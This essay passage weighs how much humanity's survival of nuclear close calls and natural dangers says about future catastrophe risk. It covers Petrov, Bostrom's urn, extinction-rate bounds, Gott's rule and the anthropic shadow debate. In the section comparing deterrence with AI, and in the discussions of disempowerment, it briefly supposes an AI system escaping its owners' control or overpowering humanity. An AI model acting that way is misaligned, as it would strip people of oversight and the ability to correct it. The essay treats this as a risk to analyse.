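One can tell each of these stories as a success. The rule requiring three officers to agree gave Arkhipov a say, Petrov checked the computer's report against common sense, and Russian radar tracked the Norwegian rocket correctly. American warning systems falsely reported Soviet attacks in 1979, because of an exercise tape, and in 1980, because of a faulty chip. Both times, officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to disaster.

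Lewis and colleagues instead think the world has been lucky, because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying orders or procedures. Petrov was covering another man's shift. On the three other Soviet submarines near Cuba, only the captain and the political officer had to agree to a launch. Weiner (2023) says that people usually describe such incidents as if deterrence "fails safe", meaning that the weapons stay unused when something goes wrong. The good outcomes could instead have been coincidences.

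Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on the Chatham House study, has developed this alternative furthest. His *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) observes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the part luck played, while scholars have failed to account for it. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence in people's control over nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

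Settling the dispute would require knowing what would have happened with different people on duty. If almost any trained officer would have doubted a report of five missiles, Petrov's judgment was part of a reliable system. If most would have passed it on and their superiors would have believed it, the world was lucky that he was on duty. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov.

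Counting the incidents doesn't settle the question either. If each of the 13 had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the world would likely get through all of them, and even at 5 percent each it would have about a 50 percent chance. The record rules out only an average chance above about 21 percent, again at 95 percent confidence.

Lewis and colleagues warn that many more incidents may still be secret. Finding them would raise the estimated risk only slightly. Thirteen incidents in 81 years is about one every six years, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/15 chance of ending in nuclear use, so the risk is about 1.1 percent a year. If historians found 13 more, incidents would be twice as common, but the chance for each would fall to 1/28, and the yearly risk would still be about 1.1 percent. How close each incident came to nuclear use is more informative than the count, and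 Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree about how close they came.

The evidence that safeguards prevented disaster is stronger for accidents with the weapons themselves. In 1980 a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), the blast threw the 740-ton silo cover 200 feet into the air, and the nine-megaton warhead landed near the entry gate without detonating. None of the many serious accidents has caused a nuclear explosion, at least partly because engineers design warheads to survive fires and impacts without one.

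### What kept the peace, and whether it would work on AI

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace* (Knopf, 2024) lists four common explanations: deterrence, a lack of situations where nuclear weapons would be useful, a taboo against using them, and luck. Knopf thinks each is part of the answer.

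Deterrence is the most popular explanation for why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, so neither could gain by striking first. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, report that many political scientists consider this an important reason the war stayed cold. They also imagine a technology that would let either side destroy the other's weapons before it could respond. Each might then attack for fear that the other would, even if neither wanted war.

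Deterrence might restrain a government that considered using AI as a weapon, if others could tell who was responsible and threaten something it valued. It would be little help against an AI system that had escaped its owners' control. Nuclear weapons do nothing until people decide to use them, and in 1962 and 1983 the people involved decided against it. An AI system that acts by itself may leave nobody in a position to stop it, as Arkhipov and Petrov were, unless its builders keep a person in the process, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

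The other two explanations that don't depend on luck also fit AI badly. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that armies seldom had a use for nuclear weapons. If so, governments gave up little by leaving them unused. But AI is useful every day, and companies compete to sell it. A taboo may develop against particular uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, but a general taboo against AI is hard to imagine now that so many people depend on it.

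Physics also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had any. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear facilities.

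The closest equivalent to uranium for AI is the advanced chips that companies use to train the strongest models. Only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could try to track them. But a trained model is a file anyone who has it can copy, and Meta and others have released models for the public to download. Nuclear inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from bomb material by how far the uranium is enriched, and nobody has an equally simple test for telling a dangerous AI model from a useful one. Still, governments have accepted inspections of nuclear power for decades, even though it is commercially valuable too.

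### Asilomar and the biological weapons ban

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, which Paul Berg's committee had requested. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The group postponed the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

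Asilomar shows that scientists can slow down before anyone has been hurt. But the field was small, its members depended on public money, and hardly any companies had yet invested in it. The episode also doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and endorsed 23 non-binding principles for developing AI safely.

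The ban on biological weapons is a harder test because it required rival armies to give up weapons they already had. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing or stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

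The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Bostrom and van der Merwe want governments to give it the power to verify compliance. No country has openly used biological weapons since it took effect, but countries gave up relatively little by forgoing them. Germs are unpredictable on a battlefield and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Countries that expect AI to make them richer and stronger would give up much more by halting its development.

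### Learning from close calls

A skeptic can reply that inspectors, direct phone lines between leaders and safe warheads didn't exist in 1945 either, and that people developed them as the dangers became clear. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1980, after the false alarm with the exercise tape, the American warning center raised its standards of evidence. Kalanyos argues in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that luck was essential in preventing nuclear war, but that living through these incidents changed how American and Soviet leaders made decisions. If he is right, early luck may have given people time to build the safeguards they needed later.

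Ronald Reagan seems to have learned this way. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack so realistically that parts of the Soviet military went on alert. A Soviet general later denied that headquarters had expected a strike, but Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he came to see many Soviet officials feared one.

Governments have acted early on some other dangerous inventions. In 1995, they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But governments often do less than experts recommend. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six practical policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The same experts gave the two most popular policies, a crisis communications network and reviews of each country's safeguards, only a 15 percent chance each of being adopted. Countries have scrapped about four-fifths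 of the roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads that existed at the peak, but this took decades, and the remaining 12,000 or so could still kill a large part of humanity.

Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. The skeptic's case is therefore strongest for AI harms that start small, such as fraud or faulty code, because people can notice and correct them. It is weaker for disempowerment, since people who had permanently lost control could no longer make corrections. In that case, the argument depends on whether smaller failures will reveal the larger problem in time, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 revealed faults in the warning system.

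### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom says humanity hasn't drawn one because it has been lucky, not because it has been particularly careful.

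He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, and they could hardly have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Among billions of people, some would have used the method for revenge, extortion or out of curiosity, destroying city after city. In 1933, nobody knew that nuclear bombs would be difficult to make. That difficulty was a different kind of luck from Petrov's shift. Uranium will always be hard to enrich, so this luck will last for nuclear weapons, but it gives no reason to expect that other dangerous technologies will be difficult to build.

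According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade, so the hypothesis covers disasters far short of extinction. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

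A long series of safe draws is good evidence that black balls are not common. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 balls at random and none was black. Laplace's rule gives the next ball about a 0.1 percent chance of being black, and gives about a 50 percent chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000. However, the rule assumes from the start, in effect, that the urn contains some black balls. Someone who instead begins with even odds between no black balls and one in 1,000 should, after 1,000 safe draws, put the chance that there are any at 27 percent. If the alternative is one in 10,000, the same draws lower that chance only from 50 to 47.5 percent.

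Inventions are also not random draws. Most, like pottery and the plow, could never have devastated civilization. Only a handful could have, and it is odd to count nuclear weapons as safe, because they could still be used.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on stronger government to prevent it. The protections Bostrom discusses would also have serious dangers. Constant surveillance of everyone might stop a lone attacker, but it could also help a dictator stay in power forever. A person can reject those measures and still accept that having survived past technologies is weak evidence about a much more powerful one.

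Bostrom also notes that, although no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, some have been destroyed by other people's. European ships and weapons were a disaster for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Those peoples had managed their own technology for thousands of years, but they could not have predicted the disaster from that record.

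## What humanity's age implies about extinction risk per century

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Some people who doubt that AI could kill everyone conclude from this that the base rate of human extinction is zero. They think anyone estimating the danger from AI should start at zero and require strong evidence before raising the estimate.

### Why the base rate is not zero

If a forecaster started with a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change her mind, not even a disaster already under way, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

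Every living species also has a perfect record of survival. So did every extinct species until it died out, and more than 99 percent of the species that ever existed are extinct. Similarly, a living person has survived every year so far, but she would be foolish to put her chance of dying this year at zero.

In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) revisits Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1/2,002, or 0.05 percent. Treating years instead of centuries as trials gives almost the same figure because the record is so long.

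Ord also explains that humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival are reassuring because they are evidence that the dangers people faced in that time were unlikely to kill everyone. Surviving that long need not have made humanity any tougher. Similarly, an atom of an unknown radioactive element does not become more stable with time, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to be of a long-lived kind.

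### An upper bound on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same record to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be. They count all natural dangers together, including undiscovered ones, and assume a constant yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is *m*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − *m*)^200,000.

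Even a small yearly risk of extinction would make humanity's long survival very unlikely. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord says that the natural risk couldn't really be 1 percent a century, because people would then have had to survive 2,000 centuries at that risk. The chance of that is 0.99^2,000, or about one in 540 million.

To find an upper bound on the annual natural extinction risk, *m*, one chooses the lowest survival probability one will accept and solves for *m*. When *m* is small, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is very close to *e*^(−200,000*m*). Setting this to one in a million gives 200,000*m* = 13.8, so *m* is about 0.00007, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Setting it to one in ten gives 200,000*m* = 2.3, so *m* is about 1 in 87,000 a year. Over a century, these risks come to about 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent. Snyder-Beattie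 and colleagues conclude that the true natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

These are upper bounds that depend on when humanity began, and the most likely value may be much lower. The 200,000-year figure is based on fossils from Ethiopia. Similar fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, and using that age lowers the bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000 a year. Starting with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent a century. Using the genus is more questionable, because several *Homo* species died out during that time and the genus lasted only because at least one species survived.

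Extinction rates for other species provide a check that isn't biased by the fact that humans had to survive to make the estimate. The highest estimate of the typical rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. That is well below both bounds for *Homo sapiens*, though slightly above the tightest bound for the genus. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, so the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed is not unusually long for a human species.

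Known natural disasters are also too rare or too mild to contradict the bounds. Asteroids at least 5 kilometers wide hit the earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may occur as often as every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived before and after the worst one of the past 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

### Dangers our ancestors did not face

The calculation covers only risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for nuclear weapons, engineered germs or climate change, and they caution against dismissing the risks of technologies such as artificial general intelligence. Early humans survived 200,000 years without facing any of these, so their survival doesn't show how dangerous they are.

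Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how easily a man-made risk could exceed the bounds on natural risk. If President Kennedy's lower estimate of a one in three chance of nuclear war in 1962 was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the chance of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest bound on natural risk.

Some dangers are partly natural and partly man-made, such as a new disease that arises in nature and then spreads by plane. Humanity's survival record still provides a rough check on estimates of these dangers. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern life has made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest bound allows.

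The relevant record for a new danger begins when the danger does. The table shows, for different starting points, the highest risk that would have left humanity at least a one-in-ten chance of surviving until now.

| Clock starts with | Years survived | Upper bound per year | Upper bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |
| Fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
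| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 1 in 36 | 94% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1 in 2.3 | Nearly 100% |

The last two rows mean that surviving for so short a time rules out very little, not that extinction is likely. Surviving four years with chatbots would be unsurprising whether the yearly risk was one in ten or one in a billion. Those years also mostly involved systems much weaker than the ones people fear. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current technology, not what comes later.

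Fergus Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, warns against the opposite mistake of using a recent starting point to predict an early end. He imagines someone who knows only the geography south of his birthplace trying to estimate how many people live to the north. If he picks a landmark just to the south, few people will live between it and him, but he should not conclude that few live to the north. Similarly, the fact that relatively few people have been born since 1945 doesn't show that humanity will end soon. Starting in 1945 makes sense only for learning what the record shows about nuclear weapons, because none existed before then.

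### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. In a PBS interview, *J. Richard Gott III*, he starts from the idea that a person is probably not observing at a special moment. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's lifetime, there is a 50 percent chance that it falls in the first half, in which case the future will be longer than the past. In general, the chance that something will last at least *Y* times its present age again is

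1/(1 + *Y*)

There is therefore a 2.5 percent chance that a species' future will be more than 39 times as long as its past, and a 2.5 percent chance that it will be less than one thirty-ninth as long. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives a 95 percent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. A century is 1/2,000 of that age, so the chance of extinction in the next century is about 0.05 percent, almost the same as Laplace's rule gives.

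Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted range. But the range is so wide that this is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems.

The main objection to Gott's rule is that people almost always know more about a thing than its age. The physicist Carlton Caves illustrated this in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). In 1999 he had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. All six dogs died before doubling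 their ages, so Caves would have won every bet.

Caves accepts that about half of a random group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives. But this is little help with a particular dog whose age is known, because anyone who knows how long dogs live should use that knowledge. He concludes that Gott's rule is the best choice only when nothing is known about how long such things usually last. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, also find problems with the details, but defend the central idea that in many circumstances a longer past makes a longer future more likely.

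We know a good deal about humanity besides its age. People are more numerous and more widely spread than ever, which should help them survive natural disasters and suggests a lower risk than Gott's figure implies. But they have also built weapons that no earlier generation had, which suggests a higher risk.

The result also depends on whether one counts years or births. Simpson makes a related argument using the number of people born so far. Because a large share of all births have been recent, humanity is much further along by this measure, and he estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2 percent a year. That is about 18 percent over a century, hundreds of times the figure from Gott's rule. A skeptic who relies on humanity's age for reassurance needs a reason to count years instead of births.

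### Ord's one in ten

Ord helped calculate how small the natural risk is, and he is also known for a high estimate of the risk from AI. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with people's), and 1 in 6 from all causes together.

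These figures are Ord's judgments, and he says each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly precise for such a subject, and is unsure which kinds of AI disaster the 1 in 10 estimate includes.

Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia, so the estimate also covers many forms of disempowerment that would leave people alive. The bounds from humanity's age apply only to extinction, so part of the gap between them and Ord's estimate comes from comparing different outcomes.

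Still, the estimate for AI is a thousand times the one for nature. Raising a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. For comparison, the philosopher William MacAskill reports in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and that statisticians call 100 "decisive". He says the arguments that AI will permanently determine humanity's future are informal and do not rest on data or on well-understood mechanisms. People who want more done about extinction also have a motive to overstate the risk. MacAskill thinks that when such reasoning leads to an astonishing conclusion, a mistake in the reasoning is the more likely explanation.

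MacAskill argues against a different claim, that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests a prior of 1 in 100 million or less for this claim, and calculates that raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 million. That prior should not be used for extinction. It is so low because he assumes a vast number of future people, who would not exist if humanity died out this century. Mogensen's reply, *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), criticizes both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

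Someone who worries about AI can also reject the prior of 1 in 10,000, because it is based on asteroids, volcanoes and other dangers unrelated to AI. Humanity was equally likely to survive two thousand centuries without AI whether AI is deadly or harmless, so that record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI.

In this view, the natural rate no longer applies because the source of risk has changed. Ord writes in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, a excerpt from his book published in Nautilus, that the most plausible existential risk from AI would come from researchers creating agents more intelligent than people. Nothing like that happened in the years the natural bounds cover.

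This reply is correct, but it only removes an upper limit on the risk. Skydiving is more dangerous than staying on the ground, yet most new hobbies are not, and a seventy-year-old man who took up chess would also be doing something whose safety he could not judge from his survival so far. Getting from "the old bound doesn't apply" to a risk of 1 in 10 requires an argument about AI itself. For example, someone might give even odds that AI able to overpower humanity will exist within a hundred years, and a 1 in 5 chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe, but neither number can be derived from the fossil record.

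It takes much less to show that AI is a bigger threat than nature. Suppose a skeptic is 99 percent sure that AI could never kill everyone, and thinks that if it could, there would be a 1 in 10 chance of it happening this century. She then puts the risk of extinction from AI this century at 0.1 percent, ten times Ord's figure for all natural risks together. To put it below the natural risk, she would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure that AI could never kill everyone. Humanity's long survival doesn't help justify that confidence.

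## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

The calculations from humanity's age rely on survival being evidence that past dangers were small. But anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, because if a disaster had killed everyone in 1400, no one would be alive to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. Some scientists and philosophers conclude from it that survival is little or no evidence about the risk of extinction.

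The philosopher John Leslie tested this idea with the story of a firing squad. Fifty marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. Most people think he should suspect that they meant to miss, rather than decide that his survival needs no explanation because he could not have observed his own death. Fifty misses are still far more probable if the marksmen wanted to miss than if they wanted to kill him.

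Suppose 3,600 people play Russian roulette with six-chambered revolvers. Half get a gun with one bullet and half get a gun with five, and nobody knows which kind they have. After one shot, 1,500 people with the safer gun are alive, and 300 with the more dangerous one. Each survivor must now spin the cylinder and fire again, but may first swap their gun for one of the other kind. If they all keep their guns, 1,300 of the 1,800 will live, and if they all swap, only 500 will. Surviving the first shot is therefore evidence that they have the safer gun, which gives them a reason to keep it.

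### The anthropic shadow

The best-known argument that survival misleads people about risk comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They consider a stretch of the past in which a very destructive event, such as a huge volcanic eruption, had a probability *P* of occurring. If it occurred, humans had a probability *Q* of surviving it. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the event occurred is

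*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

In their example, the probability of an eruption, *P*, is 0.5, and the probability that people survive one, *Q*, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption occurs on 500 and kills everyone on 450. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 50 of these, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who judged the danger by how often inhabited planets had suffered an eruption would put it at 9 percent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5, since the true figure is 50 percent.

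The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody can survive such an event, no inhabited planet has one in its past, however common they are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence when the event would certainly kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) had already used the same numbers and pointed out that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but nobody can find traces of one that happened yesterday.

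The "shadow" is the set of disasters too large and too recent for anyone to find in their own past. For example, people would not be here if an asteroid 100 kilometers wide had hit the earth in the last million years, so on this view the lack of a recent crater of that size doesn't prove that such asteroids are rare. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the shadow could shorten the earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. He worries more that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

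### Survival as ordinary evidence

The opposing view is that people should treat survival like any other observation. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 20 percent per period, and humanity then survives ten periods. The chance of surviving that long was 90 percent at the lower risk and 11 percent at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. After twenty periods, it would be 1.4 percent.

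Someone who thinks she was bound to observe survival gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, so she stays at 50 percent however many periods pass. After ten periods, she puts the chance of extinction in the next period at 10.5 percent, while the person who updates on survival puts it at 3 percent.

*Anthropic Shadow* does not discuss this example, and its formula alone is not enough to determine which of the two is right. The formula takes the true risk as known and gives the chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past. Someone estimating an unknown risk has to infer it from what survivors find in their past.

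### Jack and Jill

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the critics of ordinary statistics have left out half of the evidence. He imagines an Earthling called Jack, who lives after a long series of generations. Before each generation there was some chance of an eruption that might have ended all life. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are and can count the ones that life survived. Thomas thinks that if the series is long enough, Jack should be confident that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency he finds.

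Two effects push Jack's estimate in opposite directions. Life's survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that life survived, any particular number of past eruptions is evidence that the chance of an eruption is higher than the observed frequency, because survivors tend to have had unusually few. Thomas says that the two effects cancel out and that *Anthropic Shadow* considers only the second.

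A small example shows how they cancel. Suppose that life has survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption in total, that each eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending life, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/11 or 1/2.

| Evidence | Which chance it favors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived eleven periods | 1/11 | 281 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 1/2 | 3.9 |
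| Both together | 1/11 | 72 |

Getting heads once in eleven coin tosses would also favor a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to 1. The deadliness of eruptions does not affect the final result. Thomas calls looking only at the second row a form of base-rate neglect, because it ignores how improbable long survival would be if eruptions were common.

A reader had made a similar point in reply to *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, which uses the anthropic shadow to warn against taking comfort from past survival. In the reader's example, someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that he paints a blue tile red. People who see a blue tile at the end will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest, but they should still estimate the bias by counting the heads and ignoring the tile.

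A defender of the shadow can answer that people can see a red tile but can't see their own extinction. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. She studies Earth's history and finds the same things Jack finds. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so no selection effect distorts her data, and she should use ordinary statistics. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about both planets. The only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which gives neither of them any evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

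The usual illustration of a selection effect is a fishing net. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so her catch is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of its holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the existence of people on Earth at such a late date is evidence about the risk, even though they could not have found a fatal eruption in their past. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and argues that such problems arise for anything that has passed through an uncertain selection process, and have no special connection with observers.

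### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers disagree about what a person should infer from being one observer among many, and this affects how she should treat her own survival. There are two main positions:

- **The self-sampling assumption.** A person should reason as if she were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some group of them. Philosophers call this group her reference class, although it is a set of observers and not a set of past cases from which to read off a base rate.
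- **The self-indication assumption.** A person should also take her own existence as evidence for a world with many observers, because such a world has more places for her to occupy.

Self-sampling and self-indication both have strange consequences. Self-sampling over all humans leads to the doomsday argument that humanity probably won't last much longer, because otherwise a person alive today would be surprisingly early among all the people who ever live. Self-indication cancels that argument, but it can make someone nearly certain that the universe is full of observers without any astronomical evidence.

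Rose (2024) opened a forum discussion with the same title as Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Readers there worked out what the two assumptions imply for survival. One reader, Trammell, imagined a world that lasts one or two periods, with one person alive in each. The risk of extinction after the first period is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Someone finds herself in the second period.

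Suppose we apply self-sampling to 1,000 worlds of each type. In the riskier type, 500 worlds reach the second period, and a person chosen at random from one of those has an even chance of being the second. The chance of picking a second person from a randomly chosen riskier world is therefore 25 percent. In the safer type, 900 worlds reach the second period, so the chance is 45 percent. The odds that a second person is in a riskier world rather than a safer one are 25 to 45, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent.

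Under self-indication, she instead pools everyone in all 2,000 worlds. Of the 1,400 people in second periods, 500 live in riskier worlds, so the probability that her world is riskier is again 5/14. Ordinary updating, which ignores observers, gives the same answer. Under both assumptions, survival is therefore evidence of safety in this case, lowering the probability of a riskier world from 50 percent to about 36 percent.

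Self-sampling and self-indication can give different answers in more complicated cases. When Trammell allowed for a possible third period, self-sampling gave 40 percent and self-indication 36 percent. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, added a second inhabited planet to the two-period case, which gave 38.5 and 35.7 percent. With an unlimited number of planets, self-sampling would give about 41 percent. Trammell attributes these gaps to the doomsday argument, which makes worlds with fewer people look more likely. Finnveden pointed out that Jill would get the same results as Jack if she reasoned about observers as he does, so the gaps don't depend on being a survivor.

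To stay at 50 percent, a person has to adopt a more unusual principle. She must first take it as given that she lives in the second period, then ask which type of world she is in, with the original odds unchanged. This amounts to self-sampling from only the observers at her own stage of history, in a universe with so many planets that some are sure to have reached that stage. Trammell knew of nobody who had defended such a principle, and Finnveden thought this was a wild group to choose. It is also unclear which observers on other planets are at the same stage as people today. They might be the ones living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 200,000 years after their species appeared.

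Thomas doesn't think we should wait for philosophers to settle this before estimating risk. In his view, someone who knows a coin's chance of landing heads should normally expect heads with that probability, even if the result would affect how many people are ever born. He is content to leave open the much stranger question of what she should believe if she had no idea who or where she was.

### The argument from habitable planets

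Scott Alexander raised a different objection in the same discussion. Perhaps 99.9 percent of planets can't support life, so it seems an amazing coincidence that people live on one that can. The accepted explanation is a selection effect, since people could not have found themselves on any of the others. He asked why such effects should change estimates of how common good conditions are, but not of how common disasters are.

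Trammell answered that the two cases support the same conclusion. The long history of life on Earth is weak evidence about whether other planets are habitable, but it is good evidence that Earth's own atmosphere suits life and that its volcanoes rarely kill everything. The longer life lasts, the less plausible it becomes that Earth is a dangerous planet that has just been lucky.

After the exchange, Alexander still thought the shadow might exist if there are many inhabited planets and one accepts an odd choice of observers. He thought reasoning about such matters usually requires accepting something odd. Trammell suspected that any principle that supported the shadow would have even stranger implications than self-sampling or self-indication. No one in the exchange defended the original claim that survivors must correct their estimates by a factor such as 5.5.

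### Using the earth's age

Before the debate over Thomas's paper, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a way to estimate the risk of a disaster destroying the whole planet without relying on survival as evidence. Physicists had argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that even if the average region of space were sterilized every 10,000 years, anyone asking the question would still be in a region that had been lucky.

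For most such disasters, they looked at objects whose destruction would not have prevented anyone from existing. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it coming, because it would arrive at the same time as any light that showed it.

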